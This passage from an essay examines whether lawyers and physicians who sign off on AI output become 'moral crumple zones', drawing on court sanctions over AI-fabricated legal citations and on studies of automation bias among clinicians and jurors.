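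The duty is also nondelegable, so a lawyer still owes it after handing the task to somebody else. A partner may ask an associate to do the research, but if the research is bad and the partner signs without looking, the partner has broken the rule too. The rule does not clearly require every signer to open every case. Rankin said Wadsworth might have been "a closer call" if Morgan or Goody had made some inquiry of their own, though he thought any inquiry would probably have exposed the fake cases.

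### From Pavelic & LeFlore to the 1993 amendment

The Supreme Court described the duty as nondelegable in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). It reasoned that a lawyer who signs represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment". The court concluded that judges could use Rule 11 to sanction only the individual who signed, not the law firm.

A 1993 amendment reversed that conclusion. Under Rule 11, a firm now "must be held jointly responsible" for a violation by a partner, associate or employee unless there are "exceptional circumstances". The signer remains liable, and the firm becomes liable too, much as an employer does under vicarious liability. This is the main provision in Rule 11 that could stop a signer from becoming a moral crumple zone, because the organisation that sets the signer's workload and chooses the software also bears the loss.

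In practice, judges have often chosen not to sanction firms. The amendment doesn't define "exceptional circumstances". In Wadsworth, Rankin wrote that he could "theoretically" require the firms to explain themselves, as if a sanction against a firm were the exception. He had a practical reason not to go further, since Morgan & Morgan had already taken the measures he would probably have ordered. But training staff is ordinary for a large firm, and if it counts as exceptional, few well-run firms will share a penalty.

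The Delaware Court of Chancery, a state court that handles corporate disputes, reached a similar result in *Leiske v. Kidd* in November 2026. The defendants had complained that a brief filed that January contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer who signed it chaired the AI subcommittee of his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger. He had used an AI search tool to condense arguments, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. In his first letter to the court, he blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check, but he later accepted full responsibility.

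The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. The judge treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances and did not penalize the firm. She ordered the signer, who had led the training, to pay $2,500 himself. This was fair to him, since he knew the risks better than almost anyone at the firm. It is less clear why the training should have spared the firm a share of the penalty, since it hadn't worked on him.

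Law firms sometimes have to pay. In a 2025 California case, a court-appointed special master ordered the plaintiff's law firms to pay the other side $31,000.

### Local counsel and the lawyer who "simply signed his name"

Lawyers can usually get permission to appear in a single case in a court where they aren't licensed, which is called admission pro hac vice. Many courts also require them to work with local counsel. Reagan (2024), in *Local-Counsel Requirements for Practice in Federal District Courts*, found that more than three-quarters of federal districts require this in at least some cases. The requirement gives the judge a familiar lawyer to hold responsible. It also leads to many nominal sign-offs by local counsel, because the out-of-town lawyers often do all the research and send over a finished brief shortly before the deadline.

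Between January and June 2026, four federal courts considered the duties of a lawyer who signs a brief without checking it, and a fifth decision followed in a report that November. *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), decided in January, concerned a motion with at least eight faulty citations. A law clerk at a New York firm had researched it with two AI products made for lawyers. The firm's senior lawyer signed the motion, as did a Pennsylvania lawyer who had not read the cases and, in Kearney's words, "simply signed his name".

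Kearney found that both lawyers had violated Rule 11 but fined only the New York lawyer, who had to pay $4,000 from her own funds and not as an expense of her firm. The Pennsylvania lawyer had accepted responsibility, taken a course on AI and arranged to receive future drafts, with copies of the authorities, 48 hours before the deadline. Kearney ordered him to send the opinion and his new AI policy to a local lawyers' association as a lesson to others.

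A week later, in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas decided how much responsibility each of five signing lawyers bore in a patent case. One had twice asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, the second time telling it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour. He was caring for two dying relatives at the time and had told none of his colleagues that he was using AI. Judge Julie Robinson publicly admonished all five and based the other penalties on what each had done.

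| Signer | Part in the two faulty briefs | Further sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Outside co-counsel | Used ChatGPT and checked nothing | $5,000 fine, removal from the case, duty to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Lead lawyer, head of a Texas firm | Read neither brief | $3,000 fine, order to set up checking procedures at the firm |
| Senior lawyer at the same firm | Read neither brief; abroad on holiday when they were filed | $3,000 fine |
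| Local counsel | Read both on the day they were due but checked no citations | $1,000 fine |
| Associate at the Texas firm | Drafted other passages and made minor edits | None |

The two lawyers who had read nothing pointed out that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect their co-counsel of using it. Robinson answered that they could have avoided the risk by not signing. The associate had also broken the rule, but he had only been asked to make technical edits to the work of a lawyer with 30 years' experience, and Robinson said his superiors had put him in "an untenable position". She reduced his penalty because, in effect, he could not realistically have refused.

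A federal judge in Oregon sanctioned a local lawyer under a local rule that requires local counsel to "meaningfully participate" in a case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026), the judge wrote that this duty does not ordinarily include checking a colleague's citations, but does require more than providing a bar number and a signature. The local lawyer had taken no part in the faulty briefs, even though the court had told him to help his colleague comply with its rules and he himself had "serious concerns" about that colleague. He had to pay $14,205.66, or 15 percent of the other side's legal costs for dealing with the briefs, and the out-of-state lawyer had to pay the rest. The ABA Journal reports that the same judge had earlier imposed $110,000 in fines and fees on two lawyers in what he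 called "a notorious outlier" among AI cases.

In June, a federal judge in the Northern District of Mississippi sanctioned four lawyers in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a contract dispute in which both sides had cited fake cases. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who used AI and a local lawyer who signed without reviewing the result. The judge fined the out-of-state lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from the court for two years. She found the local lawyers careless but not dishonest, fined them $1,000 each and disqualified them from the case. She referred all four to their state bars.

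One of the two local lawyers in Mississippi had discussed the substance of the drafts with her colleague, and after the errors came to light she audited every filing her side had made. The other had never seen the briefs because he routinely let his co-counsel add his signature. Both received the same penalty. Their clients, who had no control over any of this, lost their trial date and had 60 days to find new lawyers.

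In November, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported on a federal case in Delaware. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

The local lawyer in Kansas also saw the briefs only on the day they were due, but he still had to pay $1,000. Reading the brief was not decisive either, since he had read it, while the lawyer in Pennsylvania who simply signed paid nothing. Judges in several of these cases gave weight to remorse. Robinson said she weighed heavily that the Kansas lawyer had acknowledged his duty, unlike the two who were fined $3,000. Rewarding candour makes sense if the aim is to prevent a repeat, but it means that a signer's penalty depends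 partly on how they behave after the error, not only on how much control they had before it.

### Firm policies, second reviews and the number of cases

These cases also show that a written policy does little on its own. The Texas firm in the Kansas case banned AI outright, but the ban didn't bind the outside lawyer who used AI. In Mississippi, one of the drafters, a partner, ignored her firm's requirement that lawyers verify AI output. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prominent law firms in the United States, had the same problem in April 2026, when its AI policy and a second review both failed to stop a filing with AI errors from reaching a court.

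A second review should help, but only if the reviewer opens the cited cases. It can make matters worse if each reader is less careful because of the other. The Delaware signer had two people check his citations and did not look at them again. In Pennsylvania, the New York lawyer said she had asked her clerk, who had used the AI, to confirm every citation, and that the clerk had assured her this was done.

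Nobody knows how many such filings there have been. Robinson's order cites a November 2025 *New York Times* report that the lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin had documented 509 cases in an online database. Orders from 2026 show that the total has grown since. The database counts court cases that deal with material fabricated by AI, not individual false citations, so a motion with eight invented authorities adds only one. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed and those that lawyers quietly corrected before a court became involved. In a narrower search for a 2025 law review article, Anna Conley found just over 40 cases in which lawyers had cited nonexistent authorities from AI.

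The number is little help in estimating how often lawyers make this mistake, because no one has counted the briefs they drafted with AI and checked properly. It also can't be used to judge whether fines work, because lawyers who read about such fines and then check their citations don't appear in any database. In one discouraging case, one of the Mississippi drafters apologised to the judge in January 2026 and filed AI-invented cases in a Louisiana bankruptcy court two months later.

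### Could the signers have caught the errors?

The lawyers in Wadsworth could easily have checked their citations. Looking up a citation in a legal database takes a minute or two, so checking all nine would have taken perhaps 15 minutes. Under the Learned Hand formula, this is a very small burden compared with the likely loss. The Oregon briefs, for example, cost the opposing side $94,704.38 in legal fees and expenses.

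Errors about real cases take longer to find. Robinson listed eleven faulty items in the main Kansas brief, and only one of the cited decisions was wholly invented. Eight of the items included a quotation that did not appear in the cited decision, which a word search would have exposed. Another gave the wrong reference for a real case. Someone had to read the decisions and compare them with the brief's descriptions of them to find the other two.

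One of the decisions shows how a hurried check might fail. The Kansas brief relied on *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, a real decision from 2006, to argue that a court may admit an expert's opinion even if the expert partly misunderstood a patent's terms. In one passage, the appeals court held that doubts about an expert's choice of parameters were for the jury to weigh, which seems to support the brief. But in a footnote a few pages later, the court upheld the exclusion of another expert opinion because it rested on a wrong reading of the patent. A signer who confirmed that the case existed and skimmed the first passage could have concluded that it supported the brief.

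In a similar Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants objected to fabricated quotations. Brinsa reports that the signer then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place.

A missing authority is harder still to catch. Suppose an AI system drafts a brief in which every citation is real and accurate, but leaves out a recent decision that goes against the client. The signer could check every case in the brief without discovering the omission. To find it, they would have to repeat the research, and the AI draft would then have saved them little time.

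Rule 11 allows for this difference, because it requires only an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances. A lawyer who read all the cited cases and still missed an obscure ruling would have a good defence. All the sanctioned signers in the cases above had either checked nothing or left the checking to others. Most of them therefore don't fit Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone, since they had the skill and authority to stop the filing, and a short check would have given them reason to.

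The law clerk in the Pennsylvania case comes closest to being a moral crumple zone, despite never having signed anything. The New York lawyer fired the clerk, a recent graduate, after the AI use was discovered. The clerk was partly to blame, having reportedly used AI in two other cases without telling the firm. But the lawyer had chosen to rely on a beginner, set the conditions of the work and signed the result without checking it. She paid $4,000 and stayed in practice. Kearney described the firing as "a misallocation of responsibility".

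### Why the courts insist on a personal duty

That episode is a good argument for the rule the courts apply. If signers could escape blame by showing that they had trusted somebody else, it would tend to fall on the clerk or paralegal who did the work. A nondelegable duty puts it on the person who had the power to withhold the filing.

The duty also addresses the problem of many hands. Each of the five Kansas signers could have assumed that someone else was responsible for the citations. The local lawyer relied on the Texas lawyers, the associate relied on his senior co-counsel, and the head of the firm relied on everybody. All five signed the brief, and none of them checked it. Dividing the duty among them would have made this worse, because each could then have argued that checking was another signer's job. Under Rule 11 each signer owes the whole duty, so one conscientious signer is enough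 to stop a bad brief.

Judges have no good substitute for a lawyer's word. They decide many motions on written filings alone, and if they can't assume that a cited case exists, they or their staff have to look up every one. Kearney's chambers spent time doing this. False citations also waste the opponent's money and can lose the client a sound argument. The signer can usually prevent this harm most easily. An AI system can't lose a licence or apologise to a judge, so nobody in the courtroom answers for the brief unless a lawyer does.

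The courts also consider how much each person contributed. Most of the lawyers who only signed paid less than those who drafted, and the Kansas associate paid nothing. One exception, among the precedents Kearney reviewed, is a California case from December 2025. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT without saying so paid $3,000, while the co-counsel who signed paid $10,000. Even there, the co-counsel was penalized for skipping checks that it knew how to do and normally did.

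### The lawyer as a fuse

One reply is that the lawyer serves as a fuse, a cheap part that burns out to protect the rest of a circuit and that the owner can replace without finding out why the current surged. A court can fine the signer and the firm can circulate a reminder without anyone changing the arrangement that produced the error.

Wadsworth gives this argument some support. Morgan & Morgan apparently supplied the tool that invented the cases. A firm that supplies a tool can bar it from adding citations that haven't been matched against a legal database, and can refuse to file a brief until someone has confirmed each citation. Morgan & Morgan instead relied on training and, later, a notice, both of which put the duty to check on the individual user. The companies that make the AI tools were not before the court in any of these cases, because Rule 11 applies only to the lawyers, firms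 and parties responsible for a filing.

A policy may also protect the firm more than it prevents errors. If proof of training is enough to spare a firm, the easiest course is to train everyone, put in writing that they must verify everything, and leave their deadlines unchanged. Robinson saw this problem and told the head of the Texas firm that a ban without training, enforcement or a checking procedure was inadequate. She ordered him to file a certificate describing what he would do instead, but she still fined only individuals.

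But unlike a fuse, which can't prevent a surge, Morgan and Goody could have prevented the filing by reading it or declining to sign. The argument therefore does little to excuse them, but it is a good reason to apply the 1993 amendment as written, so that the firm shares the penalty unless the circumstances are exceptional. That would give the firm a reason to check filings without removing the signer's.

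The argument will become stronger if the remaining errors are mostly subtle and firms expect lawyers to sign more work in less time. An associate with twenty minutes for each AI-drafted brief could confirm that every cited case exists but couldn't read them all. She would be in much the same position as the arborist with 240 reports a day. Under the reasoning in Wadsworth and *Leiske*, her firm might still avoid a penalty by showing that it had trained her to verify everything.

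## Physicians who approve AI-drafted messages and diagnoses

More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help clinicians answer patients' online portal messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The physician signs off on a draft by reading it, editing it if necessary and sending it under their own name. This requires judging whether the reply fits the patient, which the physician can't look up in a database the way a lawyer can check that a cited case exists.

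Researchers can plant errors in AI drafts and measure how often physicians catch them. Unlike court records, this experiment also reveals the errors physicians miss.

### Twenty physicians and 18 drafts

In a simulation published in 2025, researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 practising primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-generated replies to common patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

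- One had a typo in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four errors.

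Between 35 and 45 percent of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65 percent missed each error, so at least four physicians must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in it. A hospital therefore can't use a log of edits to show that its physicians are checking drafts properly, since a physician who softens the greeting may not have read the name of the medicine.

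In a survey afterwards, 95 percent of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggested several reasons for the misses besides automation bias. The physicians may have assumed that a draft agreed with their own view, stopped considering other diagnoses after reading a plausible one, or been tired.

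This was a small study with imaginary patients, and physicians may be more careful when a real child is ill. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which should have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be at work. We also can't tell from the miss rates how many mistakes the same physicians would have made if they had written all 18 replies themselves.

A physician could have spotted the typo by reading the draft, and could have checked the vaccination advice against current guidance in a few minutes. To catch the other two errors, the physician had to diagnose the patient from the symptoms, independently of the draft. That is most of the work of writing a reply, so a physician who always does it saves little more than typing.

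### One error every three days

Suppose a physician reviews 50 drafts a day, one draft in 100 contains a serious error, and the physician misses 65 percent of the errors. The number of errors that go out each day is then

50 × 0.01 × 0.65 = 0.325,

or about one every three days. Over a year of 220 working days, the physician would catch about 39 errors and send about 72.

The miss rate could well be higher in practice than in the simulation, because errors would be much rarer and physicians would have more reason to trust each draft. The researchers wrote that automation complacency "increases with reliability", and that the many sound drafts in the simulation may have made the physicians less vigilant.

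When errors are rare, following up a doubt is also less worthwhile. Suppose a physician feels a slight doubt or more about 80 percent of faulty drafts and 5 percent of sound ones. If one draft in 100 is faulty, then every 100 drafts will include on average 0.8 faulty ones and about 5 sound ones that raise a doubt. About one doubt in seven is therefore justified. If only one draft in 1,000 is faulty, about one doubt in 63 is justified, and the physician would have to investigate about 62 false alarms for each real error while patients wait.

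The table compares the two error rates, assuming 50 drafts a day, one minute of reading per draft, and a constant miss rate of 65 percent.

| | One faulty draft in 100 | One faulty draft in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| How often a faulty draft arrives | Every 2 working days | Every 20 working days |
| Share of doubts that are justified | 1 in 7 | 1 in 63 |
| Reading time for each error caught | About 5 hours | About 48 hours |

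A more reliable AI system is still better for patients. In the original example, 0.65 errors per 100 drafts reach a patient. If the developer reduces the AI's error rate below that level, fewer errors will reach patients even if the physician catches none. But a moral crumple zone can get worse as the technology improves. When the AI makes very few errors, the physician's review adds very little, so the physician has less real control over what reaches patients but is still formally responsible for every error that gets through.

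### Physicians trained in the use of AI

One possible remedy is to teach physicians about the weaknesses of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

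The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources, but they didn't have to. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in graded the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

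Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, so they probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it scored only about 62 percent on the three altered ones. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the rest can't have been misled by its recommendations.

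We can't tell from the trial whether the course helped. José Daniel Sánchez, who reviewed the research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that everyone in the trial had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison (Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*). There was also no group that worked without AI. The trial compares good advice with bad advice, so it can't show whether physicians with bad advice did worse than they would have done alone.

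Sánchez also argues that people rely too much on advice from humans as well as from machines, and cites an experiment. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but told some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Diagnoses suffered to a similar extent in both groups.

This result suggests that a course specifically about AI may address the wrong problem. The source of the advice still matters for responsibility because, unlike an AI system, a colleague who gives bad advice can explain it, share the blame and face discipline. An AI system can also give an opinion on every message, rather than now and then as a colleague does.

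### Warning signals

The Lahore University of Management Sciences is sponsoring a randomized trial to test whether warning signals help physicians notice and reject bad AI advice. According to Find Trial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, the plan is to enrol about 50 physicians with at least 10 hours of training in language models. Each participant reviews six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contain deliberate errors. Some participants also see a "nudge" that combines information about the AI's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

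Information about the AI's general accuracy may make physicians more careful, but it doesn't help them identify which recommendations to doubt. A confidence signal for each case does, provided it tends to be low when the recommendation is wrong. A wrong diagnosis marked with a reassuring colour could be more dangerous than one with no colour.

The wording of a warning can also affect how many errors people make when an AI system gives bad advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which non-physicians classified images made of dark and light cells with the help of an AI system. The researchers told some participants that the system was 20 percent wrong and others that it was 80 percent correct. On the type of image where the system gave bad advice, the first group made errors 13 percent of the time and the second group 20 percent, compared with 29 percent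 among people who had received no information about accuracy.

A simple change of wording may therefore prevent some errors. But if every draft carries the same warning, the hospital can later point to it as evidence that it told the physician to be careful, much as Morgan & Morgan told its lawyers to verify everything. A warning that appears only on doubtful drafts would give the physician a better chance to act, and it would be fairer to blame someone who ignored it.

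### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Physicians can also look at the sources behind an AI system's answer, as courts expect lawyers to do. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians first answered questions on their own. They then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer.

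Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with the system's help. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. The risk is clearest in the 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up the correct answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

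Chanda and colleagues did not assign misleading sources at random, so part of the difference may come from harder questions. The numbers are also small. Still, these physicians did roughly what a careful signer should do, forming their own view before looking at the evidence. They were in a similar position to a lawyer who skims *Liquid Dynamics* and finds a passage that seems to support the brief.

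### Signers without a specialist's skill

The dermatology physicians were working in their own field, but many people who sign off on AI output are not, because one attraction of AI is that it lets generalists do more of what used to require a specialist.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes how primary care physicians used AI to revise their plans for 200 patient scenarios. They left their initial plan unchanged in 22.1 percent of ordinary primary care cases but in only 7.5 percent of specialist cases. Accepting help with the specialist cases was reasonable, since the share of plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 30.2 to 60.4 percent. Harmful edits were rare. But the physicians relied on the AI most in the cases where they were least able to judge it, so they would have had trouble noticing if it had been wrong.

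Several experiments have measured what happens when the AI's advice is wrong. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each. They then showed the photographs again with diagnoses from a fictitious AI system, three of which were deliberately wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 64 to 75 percent, but accuracy on the three misdiagnosed images fell from 41 to 25 percent. The table breaks down the results for those three images by clinical experience.

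| Experience | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

The most experienced physicians did best in both rounds, but the wrong advice still influenced them, and their scores fell by the most percentage points. The result rests on only three images, which were harder than the rest even without AI.

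Experience protected radiologists more against wrong suggestions in a mammogram study that Sánchez summarises. Researchers gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than in clinical use.

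The smallest study found the widest gap between trainees and other clinicians. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to review records of children who might be autistic, partly with software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training were right 67 percent of the time and trainees were never right. The reported percentages imply four correct decisions out of six and none out of four, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. The clinicians' confidence was high whether or not the software was right.

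A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice. These findings don't mean that less skilled signers should overrule the AI more often. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear specialists and residents, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66 percent of disagreements, compared with 84 percent for senior residents and 80 percent for junior residents. Across all groups, clinicians were right 96 percent of the time when they accepted the AI's diagnosis and 32 percent of the time when they rejected it. AI support corrected 384 initial errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

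Physicians sometimes fail to use good advice as well. In a trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent on difficult written cases, hardly better than the 74 percent of those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Telling physicians to be sceptical of all AI advice would therefore do some harm, because they would also reject correct advice. Signers need to know which advice to reject, which takes the specialist knowledge the AI was supposed to replace.

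Nurses and other staff may also have to approve AI recommendations. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested 68 health professionals, 59 of them nurses, in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each participant saw 21 cases, 11 with an incorrect recommendation, and learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right. Participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations (374 of 748), although on average they rated them as less trustworthy than the correct ones. Most of the recommendations were wrong, so participants can't have missed the errors because errors were rare.

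Nurses aren't normally trained to make independent diagnoses, so if a clinic had them approve an AI system's diagnoses, their sign-off would be nominal even with unlimited time. The same goes for a general practitioner who signs a specialist's report that they couldn't have written. The deployer, not the nurse or the general practitioner, chose the system and decided who should check it, and the deployer can route difficult cases to somebody with the right skill.

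### Skill lost through using AI

A signer may have the necessary skill at first and lose some of it by relying on AI. The best-known measurement of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system.

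In the three months before the centres introduced AI, their 19 experienced physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent, or about one patient fewer in every 17. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

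The study covered 1,443 examinations but wasn't randomized, so, as Sánchez notes, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the rate may have been changing for other reasons. A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced physicians found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced ones found more polyps while they had AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

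The Norwegian trial had the better design because it followed the same physicians through all three phases. But it counted only larger polyps, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones. Three of the less experienced physicians also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies leave it uncertain whether AI makes physicians worse at working alone.

If the Polish result holds up, it will raise the same problem as the case of Flight 447, whose copilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. An employer that has its staff use AI every day could gradually weaken the skill it relies on when the AI fails. A hospital could guard against this by having physicians do some examinations without AI and tracking the results, since an individual physician would hardly notice a change of six percentage points.

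### When review does remove errors

Human review can be very effective when the reviewer has something to compare the text with. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on software that turns a clinician's speech into medical notes. It cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent.

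Reviewers of such notes have several advantages over the physicians in the patient-message simulation. A misheard word often stands out because it makes no sense in its sentence. Errors are common enough that reviewers expect to find some. A clinician who checks notes soon after an appointment remembers what the patient said and can notice when the text differs.

Newer systems, known as AI scribes, record the whole conversation and use a language model to summarise it. The summary usually reads smoothly, which removes one of those advantages. O'Kane and colleagues report estimates that 1.47 percent of the sentences in scribes' notes contained invented content, and that the notes left out relevant content from 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts. Many of these errors could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Omissions are especially hard to catch.

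Radiologists can also miss more cancers when AI fails to flag them. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) looked at scans with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that people can become less vigilant when a machine gives no warning.

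Many general practitioners check their AI notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes. Fifty-seven percent said they corrected errors often or almost always, and 14 percent described the errors they found as significant to critical. The survey could not measure how many errors the physicians missed.

Careful review also takes time. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. About two-thirds of the general practitioners in the survey saw 26 or more patients a day. At that rate, editing 26 notes would take almost two hours, yet 80 percent of the physicians said the scribes had reduced their documentation time. Some of them may have had easier notes or better software than the clinicians in the simulations, but others probably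 checked less thoroughly.

### Judging a physician who missed the error

The physicians in the message simulation had the authority to reject or completely rewrite any draft, and recognising an emergency is part of a primary care physician's job. In these respects they resemble the lawyers who signed unchecked briefs. But most of the lawyers had checked nothing, while the physicians had been asked to review the drafts and most of them still missed each error.

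Fifteen of 20 practising physicians missed the ketoacidosis, which makes it harder to say what a competent colleague would have noticed. A physician who missed it did no worse than most colleagues reading the same draft. A patient's lawyer would instead ask whether a competent physician would have recognised the danger from the parent's message alone. If so, the draft misled the physicians, but a court could still find that each of them should have read the message and formed an opinion before looking at the draft.

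The law hasn't settled on either comparison. Sánchez explains that malpractice law measures a physician against the customary standard of care, and no custom is established yet for using AI. A physician may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one.

According to a September 2026 article by Sokol that Sánchez cites, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, has received referrals about doctors who misused AI. When a claim against an NHS hospital succeeds, the health service normally pays the damages, but a doctor whom the Council disciplines can lose the right to practise.

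Sokol recommends that clinicians be able to give a reason, other than that the AI made it, for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, and that they write the reason down. This would help an investigator tell a careful physician from one who approved the output without checking it. Writing down a reason is practical for a difficult diagnosis, but a physician with 50 drafts a day would spend 50 minutes on it even at one minute per draft, and the hospital would have to include that time in the workload.

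## The radiologist before a jury: experiments on who is blamed

If a patient sues, a jury may have to judge a physician's reasons for accepting or rejecting an AI system's advice. Jurors in American malpractice trials usually have no medical training and hear competing experts before deciding whether the doctor took reasonable care. Too few cases about medical AI exist to show how jurors treat it, and most malpractice claims settle privately, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

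Researchers have therefore written fictional cases and asked members of the public to judge them. Several involve radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because radiology has adopted AI more than other fields of medicine have.

### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment with 1,334 adults in the United States. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, they chose two cases that could plausibly come before a real jury. 652 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other 682 read about a radiologist who missed lung cancer in a patient who was treated late and died.

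In *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025), participants answered one yes-or-no question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering no meant siding with the plaintiff, who was the patient or the patient's family.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. The table shows the share who found the radiologist at fault in each version, using figures from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

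| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

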